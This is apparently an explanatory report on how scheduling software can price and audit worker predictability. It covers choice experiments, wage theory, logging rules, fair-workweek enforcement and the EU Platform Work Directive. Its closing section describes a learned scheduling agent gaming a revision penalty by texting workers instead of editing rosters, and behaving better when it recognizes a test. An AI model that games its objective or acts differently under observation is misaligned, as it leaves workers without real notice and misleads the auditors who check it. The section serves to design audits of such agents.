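In the last job, workers would learn their schedule one week ahead, and it could include evenings and weekends. Applicants would give up an average of $3.41 an hour, or 20% of the typical wage on offer, to avoid this arrangement. A quarter of applicants would give up less than $1.63, and another quarter would give up more than $5.20. The average was $4.27 for women and $2.11 for men.

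When one of the two positions was marked unavailable, 13% of applicants chose it anyway. People choosing at random would pick it half the time, so about a quarter of applicants weren't reading carefully. Mas and Pallais corrected for this by calculating the true share choosing a job as (observed share − α)/(1 − 2α), where α is half the share of inattentive people. With their average α of 14.5%, an observed 70% becomes 78%. The correction hardly affects the average price, but it matters for estimating how much the most and least averse people care.

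They also put similar choices to a nationally representative sample. Respondents would give up 29% of their pay to avoid employer-set hours, and women with children under four would give up 38%. The survey had no effect on anyone's chance of a job, so respondents weren't rejecting these schedules to impress a prospective employer.

#### Notice or weekends?

The paper's abstract describes the 20% as what workers would give up to avoid a schedule "set by an employer on short notice", and Farkas cites the study as evidence that workers value reliable schedules. But the follow-up experiments suggest that applicants mostly wanted to avoid working evenings and weekends. They would give up $3.42 an hour to avoid a schedule that could include evenings and weekends but stayed the same every week, almost exactly as much as they would to avoid the short-notice schedule. They would give up $3.27 to avoid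 a fixed schedule that included weekends.

So the experiment found no sign that people disliked the changing hours or the week's notice in themselves, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule that out. Given the standard errors, people could be willing to give up as much as about $1.30 an hour, or 8% of pay, to avoid those two features alone.

The job was also less unpredictable than Ana's under Schedule C. It guaranteed 40 hours a week and a week's notice, whereas Ana gets one night's notice and her pay varies. Mas and Pallais note that they did not test on-call work or less than a week's notice, and that workers may strongly dislike both. Their pilot gave similar results with two weeks' notice. This fits the worker surveys, in which almost all the benefit of notice came from the first week or so. A designer could reasonably set λ low for changes made more than a week ahead, but the experiment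 did not measure how much pay workers would give up to avoid changes made with less notice.

### What nurses would accept

Dall'Ora, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing the rota*, measured how much nurses valued predictability separately from their views on night and weekend work. They asked 1,449 UK nurses to make 12 choices each between shift patterns. An unpredictable pattern lowered a job's value by 0.220, having no whole weekends off lowered it by 0.790, and working only nights lowered it by 1.113.

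To convert these into pay, the researchers divided by the average of two pay coefficients and treated the result as steps of 10% of pay. They found that working only nights would require 29% more pay and an unpredictable pattern about 6%. This method seems to understate the extra pay required, because one coefficient (0.232) covers a 10-point difference in pay and the other (0.525) a 20-point difference, so their average covers 15 points, not 10. If we use the 20-point coefficient alone, an unpredictable pattern requires about 8% more pay and working only nights about 42%.

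The nurses also valued having a say in their shifts. By the same calculation, they would need about 7% more pay to make up for only being able to swap shifts with colleagues, rather than choosing three or four shifts a month.

These are among the few prices for predictability itself, but they are hard to apply elsewhere. Only 2.9% of the nurses who received the survey completed it, and those who did were 50 years old on average. The choices described patterns as "predictable", "sometimes predictable" or "unpredictable", but didn't include how many days' notice each involved.

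Other recent experiments mostly measure how much workers value other features of a job. Desiere offered night and shift workers a choice between a daytime job at €15 an hour and shift work at €12 to €20. The workers wanted sizeable premiums for shift work, especially for nights and rotating shifts, but the amounts varied widely. In *Making nursing a better place*, Ejebu, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that early-career nurses in England would give up £9,419 a year for good teamwork and £6,055 for low work pressure. The study didn't cover notice, but it suggests that a hospital with a limited budget might help its nurses more by spending it on something other than stable rosters.

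### Do wages already include the price?

An economist might object that the shop has no need for a choice experiment or a λ:

1. Workers dislike unpredictable schedules.
2. They know which jobs have them, and they can go elsewhere.
3. So an employer with unpredictable schedules has to pay more to keep its staff.
4. So its wage bill already includes the cost to workers, and a penalty would count that cost twice.

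The theory of compensating wage differentials doesn't predict that the extra pay for an unpredictable schedule will equal the amount the average worker would require to accept one, because the people who mind least should end up in the least predictable jobs. If a shop needs one person on an unpredictable schedule and hires a retired teacher with no fixed plans, it doesn't have to pay a premium and nobody is worse off. So finding no premium isn't enough to refute the theory.

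But if people sort themselves this way, those in unpredictable jobs should mind the unpredictability much less than others do. In the national survey by Mas and Pallais, workers whose employers already varied their hours would give up 27% of their pay for a standard week, compared with 31% for everyone else. A quarter of the workers with varying hours would give up at least 43%. The 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so there may be some sorting, but many people clearly have unpredictable hours that they would give up a lot of pay to change.

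The wage data also go against the theory. US workers with irregular, changing schedules earn about 8% less than others with similar characteristics. The schedules may not be the cause, since workers with more valuable skills may get both better wages and better hours. Fugiel reduced this problem by following the same people, then in their 20s and 30s, through several rounds of a survey. He found no extra pay for unstable or unpredictable schedules. Employers weren't making up for these schedules with freedom to choose hours either, since workers who had them were 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to have a flexible schedule as a benefit.

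#### Where the link breaks

The second premise is the weak one. Searching for a job takes time and money, and Ana can't easily turn down a bad offer while her rent is due. She may also not know what she is accepting. Fugiel notes that contracts rarely specify unstable scheduling and that many employers advertise variable hours as flexibility. A worker who learns in her third week that her hours are unstable has already left her previous job.

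Employer power is another explanation, though the evidence for it is indirect. Fugiel cites research showing that union members were less likely to have variable hours. Farkas found that schedules became less predictable after minimum-wage increases, especially in counties with higher unemployment, where workers have fewer alternatives.

The minimum-wage result partly supports the theory, because it suggests that employers offset a legally required raise by making work less predictable. By Farkas's rough estimate, the loss of stability cost workers $13 to $30 a week, more than the raise was worth to them. Employers appear to treat predictability as an expense they can cut, but workers don't appear to get higher wages for going without it.

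The double-counting objection still applies where an employer visibly pays for late changes. If a union contract gives Ana $15 for each one, and that covers her loss, the labor-cost term already includes the loss and λ would count it again.

### Asking, watching and offering a menu

Asking people what they want is the simplest alternative to a choice experiment. Farkas cites a Shift Project figure that 66% of service-sector workers would prefer a more stable schedule. PYMNTS's *WorkWhile Targets the $20 Billion Labor Economy Scheduling Gap*, an interview with the head of a company that sells shift-matching software, reports that many hourly workers would choose a dependable schedule over a raise. Neither source shows how much money a predictable schedule is worth to workers, because their choice must depend on the size of the raise.

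The dollar figure people give when asked to value something can depend on how they are asked. In *Comparing Methods to Estimate Valuations of Job Attributes*, Feld, Nagy and Osman (2020) randomly varied how they asked Egyptian job seekers to value features of a job. The values differed substantially between methods, even as a share of salary. Feld, Nagy and Osman recommend checking such answers against what people do.

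A scheduling program could estimate how much people value predictability from the shifts they swap. If Ana gives up a shift worth $80 to avoid a last-minute change to her Saturday, she values avoiding it at $80 or more. But she can only swap if somebody agrees. *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (Uhde, Schlicker et al., 2020) quotes a nurse who said that a lot of swapping "is handled by sympathy". If coworkers won't swap with an unpopular employee, the program might wrongly estimate that the employee doesn't mind late changes.

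Researchers can also study when people offer to work. *Work Schedule Preferences and Shift Schedules of Per‐Diem Nurses* examines 309 nurses who took single shifts through an online platform. In 2022, the median nurse offered to work 15 times, while the bottom tenth offered at most twice and the top tenth at least 87 times. These offers show when the nurses were willing to work but not why. A nurse who offered to work only twice might have had small children, another job or no need for the money.

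A menu gives better information because people's choices have real consequences for them. Suppose the shop puts everyone on Schedule B and offers an extra $75 a week to anyone who will take Schedule C. The shop saves $96 on each person who accepts, so it gains $21 after paying the $75. The retired teacher accepts, as does Ana, who loses $60 a week from late notice. The single father, who loses $150, declines. Each choice shows only whether the lowest payment a person would accept is above or below $75, but a chain could estimate the whole range of these amounts by making different offers in different branches.

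If the shop offers a menu, it may not need λ at all, since workers who accept late changes get paid for them. But workers have to be able to decline safely. In the three-city survey of fair workweek laws, most workers who refused extra or different hours reported some bad consequence. If the father expects to lose shifts for choosing B, we learn very little from his choice about how much he values notice.

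### Involving workers in the rules

With all these methods, the employer or researcher decides which features of a schedule to price. Participatory methods let workers help decide. In 2021, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues proposed eliciting models of workers' well-being for use in algorithmic management. Nokhiz and colleagues mention such research as a way to model workers' preferences to help with scheduling.

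For example, Ana could use a program to choose between pairs of rosters. If she chooses 20 hours with two weeks' notice over 25 hours with one night's notice, the notice is worth more to her than five hours' pay, or $80. She might then point out that the program has left out something important, such as whether a shift ends after her last bus has gone. Researchers can't learn this from a standard choice experiment once they have fixed the list of features.

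*Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design* included a survey in its co-design process. Nurses and midwives rated the importance of aspects of their rosters from 1 to 9, and considered it important to choose their own shifts, swap them, negotiate their rosters and have equity for all staff. A designer can use these ratings to decide what to include but not how to weight it, because respondents could rate everything 9 without having to trade one thing for another.

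Uhde and colleagues studied how healthcare workers want to settle scheduling conflicts with each other. They interviewed three nurses at a retirement home, then tested the themes in a larger study with hypothetical conflicts. When asked about fairness in general, the nurses favored equality, such as giving everyone the same number of weekends off. When they discussed particular conflicts, they cared more about need. One nurse thought that a colleague with a doctor's appointment should get priority over one going to the hairdresser.

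This is a problem for any method that relies on prices. The person going to the hairdresser might be willing to pay more, and a program that used her price would give her the day off. Uhde and colleagues recommend that staff negotiate how important their needs are. Negotiation would suit a small ward better than a chain with thousands of employees, and it requires people to disclose things they may want to keep private. One nurse didn't want to tell everybody why she needed a swap, which she wouldn't have to do if she could state a price instead.

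The nurses also objected to not being consulted, whatever the result. One said, "But you need to ask me!" Even with a perfectly measured λ, she wouldn't be satisfied if the program moved her shifts without asking.

### Turning answers into λ

λ needs a unit, such as dollars per late change, and most studies price a whole schedule instead. Suppose that the nurses' figure of 8% applied to Ana, so that she would need about $34 a week to accept unpredictable hours. Schedule C gives her 10 hours of unpredictability a week, so λ would be $3.40 an hour. The program switches to Schedule B only above $9.60, so it would stay with C.

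In the roster-repair example, λ is a charge per change. The program picks repair 1 when λ is below $8, repair 2 when it is between $8 and about $26.67, and repair 3 when it is higher. The λ implied by the nurses' $34 a week depends on how many late changes a week they were imagining. If they were imagining one, λ is $34 and the program picks repair 3. If they were imagining two, λ is $17 and it picks repair 2, and if they were imagining five, λ is $6.80 and it picks repair 1. A useful survey question therefore has to state how many changes there will be and how late they will come.

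If the shop already insures Ana against uneven pay, the question also has to hold her weekly pay constant. Otherwise, her answer will include the risk premium.

#### One weight or many

Suppose a typical worker would pay $10 to avoid a late change and a caregiver would pay $30. The program picks repair 2 for the typical worker and repair 3 for the caregiver. If a quarter of the staff are caregivers, the average is $15, and using that average, the program picks repair 2 for everyone.

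Using individual weights also lets the program consider *whose* shifts to change. Suppose one of the three changes in repair 2 falls on a caregiver, and the program could move that change to someone else for $10:

| Repair | Cost | Late changes | Total with the average weight | Total with individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $940 | 1 caregiver, 2 others | $985 | $990 |
| 2, without the caregiver | $950 | 3 others | $995 | $980 |
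| 3 | $1,020 | None | $1,020 | $1,020 |

With the average weight, the program refuses to spend $10 to save the staff $20 of trouble. With individual weights, it makes the switch.

However, the same people may then get the late changes every week. A young nurse told Uhde and colleagues that others assumed she could work 12 or 13 days in a row because she had no other obligations, which made her feel like a robot. A program with individual weights could schedule everyone with a low λ as if they had no other obligations. A penalty that rises with each change to the same person's schedule would limit this, though it would also shift some changes back to caregivers.

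A compromise is to sort people into a few groups with similar preferences. *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models* (2025) does this for remote work, with four classes of employees. A shop could give each group its own λ, which takes fewer questions than estimating a separate λ for each person. But a worker who doesn't fit her group, such as a childless woman who looks after her father, would get the wrong λ.

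#### Strategic answers

If Ana knows that reporting a higher number will protect her shifts, she has a reason to exaggerate. If everyone claims $100 per change, the program always picks repair 3, even when the changes would cause very little trouble.

An auction can remove this incentive. Suppose one shift has to change, and each worker states the lowest payment they would accept for it. Ana asks for $10, Ben for $12 and the father for $30. The lowest bidder takes the change but receives the second-lowest bid, so Ana gets $12. She can't raise her payment by asking for more, because Ben's bid sets it. If she asks for more than $12, she loses a deal that would have left her $2 better off. This works less well in a small shop, where workers can agree beforehand to inflate their bids.

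#### Money, resignation and people nobody asks

The dollar amounts people give also depend on what they can afford. *What Is the Price of Freedom? (2023)*, a choice experiment with female job seekers in a developing country, found that the more affluent women would pay the most for a flexible schedule. Mas and Pallais found no clear differences by income, but the survey in which they recorded income measured prices as a share of wages. If Ana and her manager would each give up 20% of their pay for predictability, and the manager earns twice as much, a λ in dollars protects the manager's plans twice as strongly. A designer could avoid this by measuring prices in hours of a person's own pay, or by giving more weight to a poorer worker's dollar.

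People who have lived with bad schedules for years may put too low a price on predictability because they have stopped making plans. The national survey offers only weak evidence of this, since workers with employer-set hours wanted to avoid them nearly as much as everyone else did. An employer could test this by giving some employees steady schedules for two months and then asking them again. If they put a higher price on predictability the second time, their earlier answers probably reflected resignation, although people also tend to value things more once they have them.

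Some affected people are never asked. Ejebu and colleagues left out nurses who had already quit the National Health Service, and those nurses may have cared most about their working conditions. *Notification Timing for On-Demand Personnel Scheduling* had no data on real preferences, so its simulations used invented ones. Even a survey of every employee would leave out Ana's babysitter. If a late change costs Ana $20 and the babysitter $10 in lost work, the optimizer chooses repair 2 when λ is based only on Ana's answer, but repair 3 when λ includes both costs.

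## Checking that a system preserves predictability

Suppose Ana's shop surveys its staff, sets λ at $12 an hour, and announces that its scheduling program now takes their plans into account. Ana can't see λ, and she can't tell whether the program or her manager made last Friday's change. To check the announcement, someone has to compare the hours she worked with what the shop told her and when it told her.

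### What to log

For each shift, an auditor needs every roster the shop published and its publication time, every revision and who asked for it, and the hours the employee worked. Revisions are the easiest to lose. If a manager overwrites Saturday's roster on Friday night, the surviving roster will match the hours worked on Saturday and won't show the late change.

New York City already requires much of this. The Rules of the City of New York, in *§ 7-603 Recordkeeping*, require fast-food and retail employers to record when and how they gave each employee each schedule, the hours the employee worked, and any shifts employees traded. Fast-food employers must also keep dated copies of employees' requests and consents. Employers must keep all these records for three years, in software that can export them and doesn't overwrite them. An employee can ask for her own past schedules and the current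 roster of everyone at her location.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, went further in its *Recommended Software Specifications to Support Fast Food Employers' Compliance* (2025). Employers don't have to follow the recommendations, which Freedberg, Aghanori and Klaben Finegold summarize in *New York City Releases Software Specifications for Fast-food Employer Fair Workweek Compliance*. Scheduling, timekeeping and payroll systems should exchange data automatically, and the software should mark each roster as "draft" or "published". Vendors can use DCWP's *Software Specifications Checklist* to tick off the features their products have, but a tick shows only that the vendor claims to offer the feature.

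The city doesn't require shops to record the demand forecast a program had when it changed a shift, or the λ it was using. An auditor could tell from the required records that Ana's Saturday shift changed on Friday night, but not whether the program changed it to save $5 or $500. A shop that claims to use a penalty should log both the forecast and λ.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the number of changes to a schedule after publication. Another is notice, the time between the last edit to a shift and its start, which is how Kwon and Raman measured it in Los Angeles. The third is a forecast score, which measures how well Ana could have predicted her week a fixed time in advance, such as two weeks.

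Divide her week into ten slots of five hours, of which she usually works five. For slot i, let pᵢ be the forecast chance that she works, and let oᵢ be 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the forecast:

Brier score = (1/10)·Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

A published roster is a forecast in which every pᵢ is 0 or 1. If two of its ten slots turn out wrong, it scores 2/10, or 0.20. Someone who knew nothing and gave every slot a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. Lower scores are better, so a roster that is right about eight slots in ten does only slightly better than an uninformed forecast. This is because squaring the errors gives more weight to confident mistakes.

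Ana might learn to trust the roster less. If the true chance that she works a slot is q and the forecast is p, the expected score for that slot is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the error from misstating the odds, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains even when the odds are right. When one slot in five changes, each slot on Ana's roster has an 80% chance of going ahead. The first term is then 0.04 and the second 0.16, which add up to the 0.20. Ana can lower her own score to 0.16 by treating each slot as 80% likely, but only the shop can reduce it further, by deciding earlier. The second term is the slot-by-slot version of Var(H | I), the measure of unpredictability used for her weekly hours.

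The three measures disagree about some familiar arrangements:

| What the shop does | Changes after publication | Average notice | Brier score, two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts two weeks ahead, then changes two slots the night before | 2 | 11.4 days | 0.20 |
| Posts each shift the night before and never changes it | 0 | 1 day | 0.25 |
| Puts Ana on call for all ten slots, with an even chance of working each | 0 | 14 days on paper | 0.25 |
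| Gives Ana no hours, two weeks ahead | 0 | 14 days | 0 |

The on-call roster never changes because the shop never commits to anything in it. It therefore gets a perfect score on a count of changes, and also on a careless measure of notice. Its forecast score is the same as a coin toss, because the roster doesn't help workers predict whether they will need a babysitter.

But on-call work can get a good forecast score even when employees have to keep far more time free than they work. If the chance of working each slot were 10% instead of 50%, a forecast of 10% would score 0.09, much better than the roster with two mistakes. Ana would work one slot in an average week but still have to keep all ten free. So the measure has to count on-call time separately, for instance as the number of hours an employee must keep open for each paid hour.

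The last row gets a perfect score even though Ana earns nothing, so the measure also needs a minimum number of hours. New York, for example, limits cuts to fast-food workers' regular hours to 15%. If Ana's regular week is 25 hours, her minimum is 21.25, and the 15-hour weeks in Schedules B and C would generally be illegal.

A slot-by-slot score also doesn't show whether Ana's slots depend on each other. Suppose that under Schedule C, she always works three slots, never works another three, and works the remaining four only if sales are strong. Two weeks ahead, her score is 0.10, which looks good. It would also be 0.10 if the shop tossed a separate coin for each of the four slots. But then the slots she gained and lost would partly offset each other, and the average squared error in her weekly hours would be 25, compared with 100 under Schedule C. An auditor should therefore score total hours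 as well as slots.

### Meeting the target without giving notice

An employer or a program under pressure to improve one of these measures can often do so without making anyone's week easier to plan:

| What happens | What still looks good | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Managers record forced changes as employees' requests | Changes made by the employer | "Requests" bunch together on slow days, and staff tell a survey something different |
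| Temporary staff absorb the late changes | Changes and notice for permanent staff | Agency invoices and the total hours worked at each site |
| Everyone's roster comes out late | Changes after publication | Notice, and any forecast score with a fixed date |
| Rosters stay in "draft" while staff plan around them | Changes after publication | The time at which employees first saw each version |

Mislabeled changes are the hardest to catch. As in Los Angeles, employers in New York owe nothing for changes that employees request, whereas DCWP lists premiums of up to $75 for changing a fast-food worker's shift with less than 24 hours' notice. Managers may mislabel a change without lying. *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* (Lambert and Henly, 2025) draws on interviews with managers at 139 workplaces in Seattle. Many described enticing workers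 to accept a change but still considered the acceptance completely voluntary. Managers also commonly believed they owed nothing for lost hours if they asked for volunteers to go home.

An auditor can use sales records to help check whether requests to leave early really come from staff. Suppose a store logs 40 such requests in a month. If they had nothing to do with sales, about 10 would fall in the slowest quarter of shifts. If 32 do, the manager is probably asking staff to make them. This isn't proof, since staff may also prefer to leave when the shop is quiet, so the auditor should ask them whether they or the manager first suggested leaving early.

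The temporary-staff problem is simpler, as long as someone counts disruptions across the whole site. If late changes for permanent employees fall from 30 a month to 10 while last-minute agency bookings rise from 5 to 25, the total is still 35. The shop has protected Ana by shifting the disruption to agency workers, whom the measure leaves out.

Some failures are misunderstandings. Several of the Seattle managers thought they were giving two weeks' notice because they posted two weekly rosters at a time. A manager who does this on a Thursday, for the weeks starting on the next two Mondays, gives four days' notice of the first week and eleven of the second.

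### Replaying old weeks before launch

A shop can test a penalty on past demand before the program schedules anyone. The test works roughly as follows:

1. Collect the forecasts as they stood on each past date, without later corrections.
2. Let the program draw up and revise rosters from those forecasts, once with λ at zero and once with the proposed λ.
3. Reveal the demand that actually came, and add up wages and lost sales for both runs.
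4. Compare the changes, notice, forecast scores, total hours and on-call time.

The first step matters most because if the program is given the final sales figures in advance, it will post perfect rosters three weeks ahead, and giving workers that much notice will seem to have no downside.

Replaying 100 weeks like Ana's would show whether the penalty for unpredictability changes the schedules. With λ at zero, the program picks Schedule C every week, at a total cost of about $40,000. It makes the same choices with λ at $5, because late changes stay worthwhile until λ passes $9.60. With λ at $12, it picks Schedule B, at a total cost of about $49,600. A shop that used $5 could truthfully announce that its objective includes the penalty, even though employees' schedules would be the same without it.

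Replays have limits. Past sales partly reflect past staffing, as with Gap's forecasts. A replay also can't show whether employees would quit, refuse a shift or call in sick because of the new roster. And it tests only the program's output. Managers at the Gap and Los Angeles stores edited their software's rosters, so the published rosters could be better or worse than a replay would predict. A vendor could also tune its product to the test weeks, which is a reason to withhold some weeks from the vendor.

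### Worker-run audits

Outsiders can sometimes run a replay after a system is in use. In 2020 Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company, began replacing a simple pay formula with an undisclosed one. Calacci and Pentland built the Shipt Calculator with worker-organizers to check the effect, and describe it in *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (2022). Workers texted it screenshots of their pay history, and software read off the figures.

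Under the old formula, Shipt paid $5 plus 7.5% of the order, so Calacci and Pentland could calculate what Shipt would have paid for each of 5,271 orders from 140 workers. One worker received $14.00 for a $187.55 order that would have paid $19.07. Average pay, the figure a company would naturally publish, had risen slightly, but 41% of the workers were earning less than the old formula would have paid them.

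The method compares two formulas on the same order, so differences between workers or seasons can't explain the gap. It can't establish how common pay cuts were across Shipt, because organizers recruited the participants through workers' forums and the company had about 200,000 workers. Calacci and Pentland also observe that pay seemed more variable under the new formula. The standard deviation rose from $4.80 to $5.15 an order, but it hardly changed relative to average pay, which also rose. The more basic loss of predictability was that nobody outside the company could calculate the new pay, whereas anyone who knew the order total could calculate the old pay exactly.

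Workers could audit schedules in the same way by photographing each roster as it appears, which would give them dated copies that a manager can't edit. European workers can also request the data a company holds on them, as the British Uber drivers did, but Calacci and Pentland point out that such data reflect what management chose to record. For example, a text message sent at 10 p.m. asking Ana to come in the next day may exist only on her phone.

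### How New York caught Starbucks

The largest enforcement case so far combined complaints, workers' accounts and company data. According to the New York City Mayor's Office in *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025), DCWP began investigating in 2022 after dozens of complaints about a few cafés. Reports from hundreds of employees and data from Starbucks showed a wider pattern, so the agency extended the investigation to every Starbucks in the city. It found more than 500,000 violations at over 300 locations since 2021. Most employees had never received a regular schedule, and the company routinely cut people's hours by more than 15%.

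Starbucks agreed to pay $38.9 million, including $35.5 million for more than 15,000 workers. A consent order resolved the allegations (Restaurant Dive, 2025), so no court tested the agency's count.

The case is good evidence that records can reveal violations that individual complaints would miss, but it gives less reason to think that enforcement deters them. The total comes to less than $78 per violation, about what a single last-minute change can cost under the law, though this comparison is rough because the violations were of several kinds. It also came more than three years after the investigation began. Most workers will get $50 for each week they worked, so a barista whose shifts changed constantly gets the same as one whose shifts were steady.

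If an agency catches one violation in four, it has to charge four times the unpaid premium before breaking the law is no cheaper than following it. Settlements may include only a small surcharge. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Office of Labor Standards Announces Seventh Anniversary of Seattle’s Secure Scheduling Ordinance* describes a 2024 settlement over scheduling, minimum wages and sick pay in which a Jimmy John's operator paid $624,849.20 to 853 employees and $150.80 to the city.

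Agencies probably catch far fewer violations than they would like. The National Women's Law Center, in *Schedules Can Work* (2026), writes that agencies rarely have the staff or money to investigate every potential violation fully, and that the laws' many exemptions complicate the work. It recommends simpler rules and partnerships with unions and private lawyers. For example, Walmart settled a class action under Philadelphia's law for $2.6 million.

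Software could do more of the checking. Lambert and Henly found that lasting compliance was most likely where companies had adjusted their scheduling and payroll systems to monitor it automatically, because those systems kept working when managers left. Companies that pay for such a system may also be more willing to obey the law. In the three-city survey of workers, most employees who had gone home early at a manager's request said that their employer recorded it as the manager's decision, but most never got the partial pay they were owed. A payroll program linked to those records could have paid them without anyone filing a complaint.

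Surveys are still necessary for things that records can't show, such as whether Ana felt able to refuse, but they are less reliable for counting events. In Los Angeles, the survey showed a large drop in clopenings that employers' records didn't confirm. An auditor can compare the two sources on the same point, such as who initiated each employee's most recent change. If the log attributes 70% of changes to employees but employees report initiating only 20%, the auditor knows to examine the entries attributed to employees.

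### What European platforms must disclose

Outside auditors get further if the law entitles them to see how a system works. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, creates such rights for people who work through apps. It covers automated decisions about pay, working time and access to jobs, among others. Its main provisions on disclosure are these:

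- Platforms must give workers and their representatives the main parameters that a system takes into account and "the relative importance of those main parameters".
- They must provide this information before changes that affect working conditions.
- They must evaluate the system's effects on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.
- Workers can take the data they generate with them, or have the platform send it to someone else.
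- Representatives can bring in an expert of their choice when a platform plans a substantial change, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country pays the reasonable cost.
- Courts can order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, even if it is confidential.

The duty to state relative importance comes closest to requiring platforms to disclose λ. If a platform gives notice no weight in its decisions, readers should be able to see that notice is missing from its list of main parameters. But a platform could still meet the duty with a vague ranking that nobody could use to predict a decision, such as "customer demand, then worker preferences".

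The statistics the directive requires would be little help in checking predictability. On request, platforms must give authorities and representatives the average weekly hours and average income of regular workers. Ana averages 25 hours and $400 a week under each of Schedules A, B and C, so these figures couldn't distinguish the schedules. The rules on timing are weak too. A platform must explain a change to its system beforehand, but the directive sets no minimum notice period. When a platform suspends someone's account, it can give its written reasons as late as the day the suspension takes effect. The directive also applies only to digital labor platforms, so it doesn't cover an ordinary shop that uses scheduling software.

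Governments had until December 2, 2026 to write these rules into national law, and nearly all of them missed the deadline. The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws and that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) put the final number at four, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists Lithuania as the fourth. The European Commission responded by urging countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

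Countries that miss the deadline risk fines, but most workers can't count on the new disclosures until their country passes its law. Workers do have some older protections. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

### Testing a learned agent

Disclosing a conventional scheduling program's objective is informative because the program calculates it. An auditor can calculate a roster's cost and penalty and look for an alternative with a lower total. If there is one, the program has either made a mistake or stopped searching too soon.

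A learned agent acts on what it learned in training, which may differ from the objective its developers wrote down. If they penalize it for every revision it makes in the roster tool, it may learn to decide earlier, or it may learn to leave the roster alone and text Ana to ask whether she could come in tomorrow. Both habits earn the same score in training, but only deciding earlier gives her notice.

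With an agent built on a language model, the "penalty" may be only a sentence in its instructions. The agent may not weigh that sentence consistently, or remember it. Luna, for example, lost track of its own attendance policy.

An auditor can measure the λ that the agent's choices imply, much as a choice experiment measures a worker's. The auditor gives the agent a series of similar weeks in which a late change saves $2, $4, $6 and so on per hour, and notes the saving at which it starts making the change. An agent that applies a λ of $12 an hour should leave the roster alone until the saving passes $12. If it starts making the change at $7, its effective λ is about $7, regardless of the value in its instructions. If there is no clear threshold, its λ isn't stable enough to rely on.

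The test has to include every way the agent can change someone's plans, including messages and on-call requests. The test weeks should also look like ordinary ones, because an agent that can recognize a test may behave better during it. An auditor can still try only a small sample of situations, so the shop needs to keep logging afterward in a system the agent can't edit. It would also have to repeat the test whenever it changes the underlying model, as Luna's shop did within a year, even if the stated λ stays at $12.
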